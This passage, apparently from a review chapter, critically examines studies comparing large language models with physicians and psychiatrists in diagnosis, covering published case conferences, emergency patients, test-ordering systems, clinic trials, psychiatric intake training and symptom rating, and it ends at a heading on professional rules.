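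Most of these studies never measured clinicians' accuracy, so their figures do not support a return to unaided judgement. They do limit what a psychiatrist can conclude from Grove's tally, which concerns formulas as a class and does not show whether a particular formula works. Even a model that ranks new patients well may not improve their care. Of the 308 models that Meehan and colleagues reviewed, only two, both for the risk of psychosis, came with a calculation of whether using them would do more good than harm.

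## Large language models against physicians

The formulas in Grove's count took a fixed list of facts and chose among a few outcomes. INTERNIST-I covered hundreds of diseases, but a doctor first had to translate the patient's history into its vocabulary. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, can work from a doctor's notes as they stand. This removes much of the data entry that kept doctors from using the older programs. An LLM can also generate questions to get more information, and it can suggest any diagnosis that has a name. The contest therefore now includes deciding what information is worth having, which Meehl had left to people.

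### A mechanical method only under certain conditions

An LLM writes its answer a small piece at a time, usually drawing each piece at random from the likely ones, so the same case can get different diagnoses on different runs. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, list further sources of variation. The company may update the model, the wording of the prompt can change the answer, and earlier cases in a session can influence later ones. They recommend using a locked version of the model, a separate session for each case and fixed sampling settings.

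An LLM is a mechanical method, with exactly reproducible output, only if its version, prompt and sampling settings are fixed. Even then it may not fully qualify, because some randomness can remain. A doctor who types questions into a chatbot is doing something closer to consulting a colleague, since the same question may get a different answer next time.

Goldberg's judges lost accuracy because they were inconsistent, and averaging helped them. Researchers can do something similar with an LLM by running it several times and taking the most common answer. If a case has two possible diagnoses and the model picks the right one in 60% of runs, the majority of five runs will be right 68% of the time. But if the model is right in only 40% of runs, the majority will be right 32% of the time. Voting makes the model more consistent, which improves accuracy only on the cases it already tends to get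 right.

An LLM, even a locked one, is trained mainly on text, much of it written by doctors and medical writers, rather than on the recorded outcomes of a series of patients, so it is not an actuarial method. Among the older methods, it may most resemble Goldberg's model of the judge, although it imitates many judges at once. Like that model, it can reproduce mistakes, including those its many judges share. It is not an automated clinical program either, because no expert wrote its rules and nobody can print the rule behind a diagnosis as MYCIN's users could.

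A hospital could make the model's output actuarial by calibrating it. If 70 of every 100 patients to whom the model gave a 90% probability of disease turn out to have it, a table can replace the 90% with 70%. Such corrections will often be needed, since McKinney and colleagues cite studies in which LLMs were overconfident. The table would hold only for that version of the model and that kind of patient, so each update to the model would require a new table.

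### Published case conferences

In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed testing diagnostic computers on difficult written cases, and researchers have done so ever since. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on all 143 diagnostic case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2021 to September 2024. INTERNIST-I had performed poorly on cases of the same kind. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%.

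The second figure is the fairer comparison with INTERNIST-I, which got credit only if it concluded the diagnosis or ranked it first. INTERNIST-I found 58% of the diagnoses, but only in cases whose diseases it covered, so it would probably have done worse on an unselected series like this one. Measured by the second figure, the advance over four decades is smaller than it appears from the 78% figure, although the two studies used different cases and INTERNIST-I needed somebody to code every finding by hand.

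In 2025 Mitchell Feldman and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital tested DXplain, a diagnostic program built on curated knowledge and developed at their hospital, against two LLMs on 36 cases. When the cases included laboratory results, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 72%, ChatGPT in 64% and Gemini in 58%. Differences of that size could easily be chance in so few cases, and newer models have since replaced both LLMs. Even so, DXplain evidently remained competitive after its reputation had faded.

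An LLM's training data may include a published case and its answer. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training data ended. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, not a significant difference. However, these percentages imply that only about 34 cases came after the cutoff, too few to rule out a moderate advantage from memorized cases.

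The o1-preview study also used six cases from the 1994 comparison of QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. The full texts of these cases have never been released. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional reference sources. The paper's abstract states that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments, but with only six cases this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Another experiment scored how well the reasoning was written up, and the model received full marks on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. The model was not significantly better than any comparison group at listing the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss, which matters more to patients than how the reasoning is written up.

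Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, compared an LLM with the expert discussants. Their system, Dr. CaBot, searches more than 1.6 million abstracts from medical journals and writes a discussion, with citations, in the style of the published ones. They tried to give the system and the discussants the same information by excluding cases in which the discussant had known the diagnosis, treated the patient or used facts missing from the published presentation. Five internal medicine physicians then read pairs of discussions without knowing which one the computer had written.

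The physicians identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials, whereas guessing would have produced about 31 correct answers. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of text were indistinguishable, but readers who are wrong much more often than chance are noticing a real difference and misinterpreting it. The physicians apparently thought CaBot's discussions looked more like an expert's work than the discussions experts had written.

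The physicians also rated CaBot higher on the quality of its diagnoses, justification and citations, and on how well it would engage learners. These opinions about a text cannot replace a check against the pathologist's answer, since clinicians in Chase's thesis had praised the better-written MMPI reports over the more accurate ones.

A harder test used referral letters for 72 patients whom the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme, was considering. CaBot, now running on the newer GPT-5.4, named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases. For most of these patients, the test compared CaBot's answer with the network's leading suspicion from the records rather than a confirmed diagnosis. Some letters already mentioned the answer. In 26 cases whose letters did not, CaBot named the disease or gene in eight. That is a much lower rate, but these patients' own doctors had failed to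 explain the illness after extensive tests, and running a letter through a model costs almost nothing.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

In published cases, a clinician has already selected the facts and removed the false leads. Brodeur and colleagues therefore also tested o1, the full version of the model, on 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's care, the model and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses, using the unedited text of the patient's health record. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without being told who had produced them. The table shows how many patients had a list that included the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

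| Information available | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission, it had almost no lead over the better physician. The differences at the first two points were statistically significant. The journal version dropped the word "superhuman" from the title of an earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which used 79 cases and found much the same pattern.

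The model and the physicians had the same text, as a fair comparison requires, but neither saw a patient. An emergency doctor also notices how ill someone looks, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians routinely use such information. The model also depended on staff who had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. Like Meehl's comparisons, the test compared ways of combining facts that people had gathered, although here the facts were in untidy prose.

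Two internists are also a small sample of physicians. Their scores differed by 5 to 9 percentage points, and an emergency specialist might have done better or worse than both. The main job at triage is to decide who needs treatment first, not to name the final diagnosis.

The blinding was less effective than the paper suggests. One scorer answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists, correctly identified the source of 15.2%, and was wrong about the remaining 1% or so. More than nine in ten of this scorer's guesses were therefore right, so about one list in six must have had something recognizable about it. The other scorer almost never guessed, and those guesses were little better than chance. Bias in a sixth of one scorer's marks could account for some of the lead at triage, but probably not all of it.

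### A system that orders the tests

In these studies, researchers gave the model the facts instead of having it ask for them. Some older programs did choose their own questions, including one for kidney disease in 1968. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) attribute the limited use of such programs to the labour of collecting expert estimates of how each finding relates to each disease. An LLM does not need these estimates. Nori's team at Microsoft built a test of how well LLMs gather information.

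Researchers turned 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. The player, human or computer, begins with two or three sentences about the patient and may ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. An LLM holds the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, this LLM invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would reveal that the player was on the wrong track. Another LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the system adds up the cost of the tests.

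Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one LLM play five doctors who debate each step. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, another argues against the leading diagnosis, another objects to unnecessary expense, and the last checks for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel first asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

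On average, the panel affected cost more than accuracy. Alone, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at $7,850 per case. With the panel, it diagnosed 81.9% correctly at $4,735 per case. The accuracy gain was not statistically significant for o3, though weaker models gained more.

The 2025 comparison with physicians was lopsided. Twenty-one generalists with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%, but Nori and colleagues had barred them from using search engines and other online medical sources, mainly because they could have found the published answers. Microsoft's later study, published in *Science* in October 2026, added physicians who could consult reference materials. The company announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

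| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% (resources not specified) | |

Letting physicians look things up narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47, which is still very large. The comparison remains unfair mostly because the study tested generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists, and did not include specialists or teams. On the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's usual work, the gap was smaller, at 33 points.

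LLMs also ran the test, and physicians checked their work. In the 2025 version the judge was o3, which also powered the best version of MAI-DxO, so its grading might have been biased towards its own phrasing. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. Physicians also reviewed 508 answers from the LLM that held the case files. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. The criterion therefore looks sound for these cases. The simulated patient is more doubtful because it answers every question precisely and in clinical language, which few patients do.

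Every patient in the published set has something seriously wrong, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Meehl's base rates explain why this matters. Suppose one patient in 1,000 at a general practice has a rare disease, and a system detects 83% of these patients but wrongly suggests such a disease in 2% of the others. It would raise about 24 false alarms for each case it found. The 2% is invented, but a system with a much higher false-alarm rate could still score very well on the case conferences.

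### Doctors with the model's help

Randolph Miller had criticized the use of the computer as an oracle and argued that researchers should test the doctor and the program together. Ethan Goh and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in late 2023 and published the results in 2024. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six of the unreleased 1994 cases with either the usual references alone or those references and GPT-4. In 2025 they reported a similar trial on deciding what to do next for a patient. Also in 2025, Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google published a study in which clinicians worked through 302 case conferences with help from a search engine or an LLM. The first two rows below give median scores, and the last gives how often the right diagnosis was among the first ten.

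| Study | Doctors with ordinary resources | Doctors with the LLM | LLM by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, next steps | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| McDuff, case conferences | 44% | 52% | 59% |

In the first trial, the difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance. The doctors given GPT-4, which scored 92% on its own, gained almost nothing from it, much like the judges who saw the Goldberg rule's answer and overrode it. But Goldberg's judges saw the rule's answer for every profile, whereas these physicians had to write their own prompts and may never have asked for a full diagnosis. When GPT-4 was tested alone, the researchers supplied a prompt they had prepared.

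Training may partly explain the difference from Goh's result. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave physicians in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction in using AI before a similar trial. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71% and those without it 43%. The trial shows that doctors can benefit a great deal from an LLM, but it does not prove that training explains the difference, because these physicians had a much lower baseline than Goh's and so had more room to improve.

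A model's mistakes can also mislead physicians. In a second trial by Qazi's group, 44 physicians trained to use ChatGPT received its recommendations on six cases, but for half of them the researchers had planted mistakes in three of the cases. This half scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. They missed many of the errors, although they had presumably learned that ChatGPT can be wrong.

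The pattern extends well beyond medicine. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two. It tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved LLMs, and many used tasks in which the person only had to accept or reject an answer.

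Grove and Meehl's arithmetic for disagreements needs a small change to cover open-ended diagnoses, because the doctor and the model can now both be wrong:

doctor's hit rate − model's hit rate = d × (h − m)

where d is the share of cases on which they disagree, h the share of those that the doctor gets right and m the share that the model gets right. Suppose that they disagree on 30 cases in 100, that the doctor is right in 6 of them, the model in 15 and neither in 9. A doctor who always keeps to his own opinion loses nine cases compared with following the model. One who could tell which six to keep would gain six instead. The potential benefit of working together is therefore real, but it depends on recognizing one's own correct exceptions.

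Buckley and colleagues suggest that doctors gain little because they usually receive only a diagnosis, and that they would do better if they could inspect the reasoning behind it, as they can with a colleague's second opinion. This is plausible for doctors who know enough to find flaws in it. But CaBot's arguments impressed physicians more than real experts' arguments did, and a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than the diagnosis alone.

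These trials used GPT-4, GPT-4o and models of similar age. On Goh's five cases about next steps, o1-preview scored 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4. Physicians using GPT-4 had scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview only by itself. If doctors' unaided score stays at about 34%, overriding a model this strong is more likely to be a mistake than overriding GPT-4 was in 2023.

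### From simulated patients to clinics

Google's AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is an LLM that takes a history by exchanging typed messages with the patient. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Tao Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians without being told which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors on 25 of 26, including empathy.

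The format suited the computer, because few physicians take a history by typing, and they could not see, hear or examine anyone. Slack's patients had also liked his computer interview, but AMIE, unlike his program, can understand answers in the patient's own words. Testing it on actors with a script cannot show how it would cope with someone who is frightened, confused or hiding something, and provides no patient outcomes to measure.

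The largest early study in working clinics took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI reported it in 2025. Their program, AI Consult, ran GPT-4o in the background of the electronic record. At certain points in a visit, it checked what the clinician had written and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians made every decision, but they had to look at a red signal, which meant a possible safety problem, before going on.

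The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used the program and others did not. Independent physicians then reviewed the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 20 in 100 visits had a diagnostic error without the program, about 17 would have one with it.

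AI Consult avoided several of the faults that had made older programs fail. It did not require clinicians to enter data twice, which Miller had advised against in 1994, or to realize that they needed advice before they could get it. But the reviewers judged written records, and a clinician who responds to a yellow signal by recording one more symptom will look more careful on paper whether or not the patient is better off. Structured forms had improved diagnosis in the Leeds trials without computer advice, and some of Penda's gain may likewise have come from fuller histories. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the evaluation, though the reviewers were independent.

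Patients' own reports are less open to this objection. When clinic staff followed up, 3.8% of patients in the group with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A study would need about 24,000 patients with follow-up in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, and more after allowing for each clinician seeing many of them. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so a real reduction in errors may barely change these percentages.

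Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO in a hospital as well, with real patients instead of simulated ones. According to EconoTimes, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. To find out whether the system improves patients' health, researchers would also have to give its advice to some doctors and withhold it from others.

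### What happens to the doctor's skill

Leaving the final decision to a doctor protects patients only if the doctor can still make it well. The best-known evidence that computer help can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, not from LLMs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program that marks possible polyps on the screen. They compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

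A fall of six percentage points in experienced doctors within months is worrying. But the study did not randomize anyone, and the centres used the program for only some patients, so the mix of patients examined without it may have changed. The doctors also did more colonoscopies in the later period and may have been more rushed. The surgeons at Leeds had slipped back towards their old level when their trial ended, as one would expect if a tool helps only while it is in use, but the Polish doctors apparently fell below their old level.

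AI assistance may not affect skill at diagnosis from a patient's history in the same way as skill at spotting polyps, which depends mostly on attention to the screen. The closest evidence on LLMs comes from Qazi's trial with planted errors, in which physicians deferred to bad advice while they had it. The trial did not test whether they would diagnose worse after losing it. To test for lost skill, researchers would have to give some doctors an LLM for months, then take it away and test all the doctors on new cases.

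Students pose a harder problem because they have no established skill to lose. A student who always sees the model's list of possible diagnoses first may never learn to produce one. Whether that matters depends partly on how good the model is, just as few people mind that doctors can no longer calculate a drug dose with a slide rule, because better tools have replaced it. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the model's mistakes needs them to practise without it at least some of the time, and must accept that they will make more errors of their own when they do.

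## Large language models in psychological and psychiatric assessment

Briefly's *AI Diagnoses Mental Health Disorders With High Accuracy* cites a 2025 poll of 1,742 psychologists in which 56% had used AI at least once in the past year, up from 29% the year before. LLMs can attempt everything the older programs did: turn test scores into prose, interview patients and name their disorders. Their diagnoses are hard to test, as DIAGNO's were, because psychiatry still has few ways to check a diagnosis except against another clinician's opinion.

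### Interpreting tests and writing reports

An MMPI program of the 1980s could print only sentences its author had written in advance, each attached to a rule, whereas an LLM composes new sentences for every patient. Lachar could tabulate each statement for the children's questionnaire against outcomes, but nobody can list every statement an LLM might make, so researchers have to test the finished reports.

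*From data to depth*, from the American Board of Professional Psychology, describes a careful use of ChatGPT-4o. A psychologist evaluating a 20-year-old man before he entered a seminary gave the model the man's early memories and his answers to a sentence-completion test. The psychologist removed names and identifying details, looked into the security of the paid subscription and checked the output. Although the case illustrates the model's writing, a single case can't establish how often the model is right.

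The MMPI-3, the newest edition of the test, has no clinical scales or code types, as BastionGPT's *MMPI-3 Report Write-Up*, a vendor's guide, points out. An LLM's training text presumably includes decades of writing about 2-7 profiles and the conversion V, which come from earlier editions, so the model may wrongly apply those terms to the MMPI-3. A reader unfamiliar with the new edition could easily miss the mistake.

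In the largest of these comparisons, *Human vs. Machine*, 249 licensed psychologists rated reports that GPT-4 and people had written on invented cases of attention deficit disorder, intellectual disability, depression and anxiety. They preferred the human reports for style, organization and overall quality, but GPT-4's for their recommendations. Most were uncomfortable with both kinds of report. The study used eight reports, one by GPT-4 and one by a person for each condition, and none was a bogus report. The psychologists rated each report as a whole on six qualities, whereas the raters at Walter Reed had judged each sentence. Because the patients were invented, the study could measure which reports psychologists preferred but not whether the statements in them were true.

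*GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of the quality of GPT-4's reports, the risk of invented content and clients' satisfaction. Checking for invented content improves on asking whether a report reads well. The clients' satisfaction is weak evidence because people tend to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves (the Barnum effect).

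A better test could follow the design of an older study. Epstein and Rotunda (2000) gave each of 155 psychologists one of four packets about a hospital patient: an MMPI-2 profile alone, the profile with demographic facts, or both of these with either a computer's report or a clinician's. The psychologists then described the patient, and the researchers compared their descriptions with the ward staff's symptom ratings. The descriptions by psychologists who had the clinician's report matched the ratings most closely. Repeating the study with an LLM's report and a bogus one could show whether readers learn anything true about the patient from the LLM's report.

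*From Five Dimensions to Many* also replaces opinions with answers that a researcher can mark. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), an LLM receives a person's answers to 20 personality questions and predicts that person's answers to other questionnaires, in one condition with a written summary of the personality added. Chase had found in 1974 that experts' prose lost much of the accuracy of their direct ratings, and this design can show whether a model's prose does too. (Studies such as *MindShift* (2025), which give the MMPI to the models themselves, do not bear on how well a model interprets a patient's answers.)

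### Training an interviewer on simulated patients

A psychiatric intake is the first interview, in which a clinician takes a history, checks for danger and forms a provisional diagnosis. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) taught a small Google model to conduct intakes by typed messages. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to score higher.

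The training needed patients. Another model wrote 48,243 of them, each with a diagnosis, a history, a personality and some facts to hold back. A second model played the patient and updated two hidden settings after every message, one for mood and one for truthfulness. A blunt question about suicide might therefore get a denial at the start of the interview and an honest answer later, once the interviewer had built some trust. At the end, the interviewer submitted a ranked list of diagnoses and a treatment plan, and the model that had written the patients graded the whole encounter:

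reward = 3 × clinical score − worst clinical error − worst safety lapse − technical errors

The clinical score runs from 0 to 1 and is multiplied by 3 in the reward. The reward drops by 3 points if the model recommends a treatment that is dangerous for the patient, and by 2 if it misses a sign of acute danger. An interview that scores 0.9 but misses a hint of suicide would therefore get a reward of 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, while a clumsier one that scores 0.7 and catches the hint would get 2.1. The model interviews the same patient several times, and training makes its choices in interviews with above-average rewards more likely. If these two interviews were the whole group, the average reward would be 1.4, and the model would shift towards the clumsier but safer one.

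This gives the model far more feedback than a clinician gets, but all of it comes from other models. No clinician individually reviewed the diagnoses and treatments attached to the training patients. The interviewer was therefore trained to meet a model's standard of good psychiatry, and the test was whether psychiatrists would agree with that standard.

### Psychiatrists in the patient's role

Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each patient had one interview with the trained model and one with the same model before training, under identical instructions. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them, and gave the trained model the higher total in 46 of the 60 pairs.

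| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| List of possible diagnoses rated appropriate | 33% | 68% |
| Treatment plan comprehensive and appropriate | 27% | 47% |
| Some inappropriate treatment recommended | 20% | 12% |
| Invented or falsely recorded details | 8% | 2% |
| Interviewer's turns (median) | 8 | 60 |

Training clearly helped, although the differences in inappropriate treatments and invented details could be due to chance. The untrained model stopped after about eight turns (last row), and the largest gains were in taking the history, so a good part of the benefit probably came from asking for more facts, as with the structured form at Leeds. However, scenarios with a bigger difference in length did not show significantly bigger gains.

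No human clinician conducted any of the interviews, so the study cannot show how the model compares with a psychiatrist. More than half of the trained model's treatment plans scored below 3 (satisfactory) on the clinical skills scale.

Schmidgall and colleagues also ran the same 60 scenarios with simulated patients and the automatic grader, to test how well simulation could replace people. The trained model again did better, but the simulation was not a reliable guide to how much better it was or for which patients. Relative to the variation between cases, the gain was about three times as large as with psychiatrists, and the gains in individual scenarios were barely correlated between the two tests (.09). Its interviews were also much shorter, at 16 turns instead of 60.

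The automatic grader was part of the problem. When it marked the same transcripts as the psychiatrists, it chose the same winner in 41 of 60 pairs, or 68%. Both strongly favoured the trained model, so they would have agreed on 72% by chance, which gives

κ = (.68 − .72) / (1 − .72) = −.14

Agreement on individual pairs was thus slightly worse than chance. Only one psychiatrist marked each transcript, so some of the disagreement may reflect that psychiatrist's own inconsistency. The grader's scores did correlate moderately with the psychiatrist's, at about .58, across the trained model's interviews. The grader also came from the same family of Google models as the interviewer. With a grader from OpenAI, the model's lead on a larger set of simulated patients shrank from 0.27 to 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 1.

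The model's most serious failures were omitted questions. In 13% of 256 simulated cases designed to provoke mistakes, it failed to send a patient in acute danger to urgent care, down from 31% before training. Many of these patients hid a crisis behind a harmless physical complaint. A filter that blocks dangerous prescriptions by detecting their wording cannot detect a missing question. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore want a checklist that stops the interview from ending too soon, and a clinician to verify the result.

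Typed messages also don't show the slowed movement of severe depression. Morgan and Sireling described an earlier computer interview that missed this sign. An interviewer who can't see the patient may mistake the slowness for the withdrawal of schizophrenia.

### Real patients

The *Briefly* article describes a larger test, in which a GPT-4-based assistant conducted diagnostic interviews with 550 real people and was highly accurate. Of these participants, 450 reported a condition that a professional had diagnosed and 100 were healthy. They provide better evidence than actors, but the comparison was easy because people with an established diagnosis have often learned to describe their symptoms in a clinician's terms, unlike people at a first appointment. A harder test would use a mixed group of new patients, whom clinicians then assess without seeing the computer's answer.

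General medicine is further ahead. Schmidgall and colleagues cite a prospective feasibility study of conversational diagnosis in primary care clinics, published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, but note that such evaluations have largely left out psychiatric patients. The interview supplies most of the evidence in psychiatry, whereas an examination or a blood test can make up for a poor interview in general medicine.

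### Rating symptoms from a transcript

Some researchers have people conduct the interview and give the model only the transcript. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten LLMs with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews. The LLMs rated 100 symptoms in each interview, the clinicians rated the same interviews from video, and an expert panel supplied the criterion. The table gives the proportion of items that GPT-5.1, one of the two best models, rated correctly.

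| Simulated patient | GPT-5.1 | Average clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | .81 | .79 |
| Mania | .76 | .68 |
| Schizophrenia | .60 | .58 |

The model did slightly better than the average clinician, although it could not see the patient. But there were only three patients, and the model was chosen as the best of ten on those same cases, so its lead may not hold for other patients. Clinicians tended to record symptoms that were not there, while the models too often answered that they could not assess an item, even when the transcript contained enough to judge it. In simulated disagreements between two clinicians, letting an LLM decide was more accurate than picking one clinician's rating at random. A model that makes different mistakes from a clinician may therefore be useful as a second rater even if it is no more accurate.

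Agreement on a total can hide disagreement about the patient. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o scored the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression, from interviews with ten simulated patients, whom three senior mental health experts had created and played. Its totals were nearly as reliable as the experts', at .97 compared with .99, where 1 is perfect. But the experts were perfectly consistent on 11 of the 21 items and ChatGPT on only two, and it tended to score insomnia too high. If a model overrates insomnia by two points and underrates guilt by two, the total is right and the description wrong. (The reported difference in totals, p = .027, comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .05.)

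Results also vary by disorder. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy* (Na, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Med-PaLM 2 matched clinicians in scoring depression from interviews but was less dependable on post-traumatic stress disorder. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's open-ended interviews correlated at most .44 with standard personality measures. That is about a fifth of the variation, too little for the interviews to replace a questionnaire that takes a few minutes.

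### A diagnostic manual as a program

LLMs can also help write the kind of program that Spitzer wrote by hand. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, gave an LLM the criteria for four mood disorders from the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, and had it translate them into a logic program, which consists of rules and facts. A simplified rule might require at least two symptoms for two weeks, one of them from a core list, and an earlier episode. The facts are a patient's symptoms, how long each has lasted and any past episodes. A non-AI program then works out which diagnoses follow.

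The LLM's best draft contained serious errors. It considered past episodes but not current symptoms, apparently because the manual uses the phrase "history of" for certain episodes. It also defined a mixed episode in terms of manic and depressive ones, although the manual defines it separately. Kim and Wang corrected the draft by adding 57 lines and removing 10, which lengthened it from 107 lines to 154. They tested each method on 30 invented patients.

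| Correct diagnoses out of 30 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM diagnoses the patient directly | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| LLM's program, without expert correction | 22 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4o's program after correction | 30 | | |

(Gemini's program also gave four patients a wrong diagnosis along with the right one.) The perfect score shows that Kim and Wang translated the manual's criteria faithfully, not that the patients had those disorders. They took the correct answers from a program they had written themselves and checked against the manual, and then corrected the LLM's program to follow the same manual.

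One invented patient has had delusions, disorganized behaviour and a sense of outside control for about four weeks, and had one depressive episode in the past. The corrected program diagnoses a single-episode depressive disorder because the past episode satisfies the rule. When all three LLMs diagnosed the patient directly, they found no mood disorder, and the study counted this as an error. A psychiatrist would want to consider schizophrenia, which was not on the program's list. The program applies the rule correctly, but it could still mislead a clinic that treated its answer as the whole diagnosis.

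The method still has advantages. Anyone can read the rule behind an answer, the same facts always give the same diagnosis, and the patient's data never go to an LLM. The finished program is an automated clinical program by the definitions used for the older systems, but like DIAGNO, it still needs someone to decide whether the patient is depressed or merely tired.

Explicit rules may also reduce overdiagnosis. Four of Kim and Wang's 30 patients had no mood disorder. When the models diagnosed patients directly, GPT-4o diagnosed a mood disorder in two of these four, and Gemini and Llama each did so in three. GPT-4o's uncorrected program diagnosed none. PsyPost's *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* describes a separate study, which found that chatbots overdiagnosed when they worked without expert-written rules.

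Bang and Jung (2025), in *Promises and pitfalls of large language models in psychiatric diagnosis*, compared GPT-4 with 11 psychiatry residents. GPT-4's F1 score was 63% and the residents' was 47%. This score falls both when a method misses diagnoses and when it adds wrong ones. But GPT-4 made errors about additional disorders at a rate of 30%, compared with under 1% for the residents. The residents improved with GPT-4's guidance, perhaps because they could take its main suggestion and ignore the additional ones.

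### Wording, repetition and bias

A clinician may describe the same patient in a story or a list, and the diagnosis should not depend on which. Fong and Esposito (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models*, tested this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 the same 46 cases in both forms and with different prompts. Li and colleagues count prompt sensitivity and answers that change over time among the main unsolved problems of psychological measurement with LLMs. They also report trouble with reverse-scored items, such as "I seldom worry" on an anxiety scale, where agreement indicates less anxiety.

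A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* examined separately whether an open model's ratings of suicide risk agreed with one another and whether they agreed with those of four experts. The researchers had the model rate 100 conversations from a crisis text line for young people, using several prompts and levels of randomness.

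Researchers can test a model for bias by changing only the patient's group and seeing whether the assessment changes. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* applies this test to gender and sexual orientation in descriptions of anorexia and bulimia. A changed answer can be justified, because eating disorders are more common in women and a good diagnostician takes base rates into account. The model is biased if it adjusts by more than the true difference, or if it rates severity differently when the symptoms are identical. Na and colleagues cite work in which even accurate models were unfair to some demographic groups, and in which prompts that asked for fairness substantially reduced the problem without lowering accuracy.

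Cultural bias is harder to test for, because the standard used to judge the model may share it. Li and colleagues call cross-cultural validation insufficient. Schmidgall's interviewer worked only in English and learned American practice, including the rules on emergency detention. A patient elsewhere may express distress differently, and a grader with the same American background would not notice if the interviewer misunderstood.

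### Professional rules

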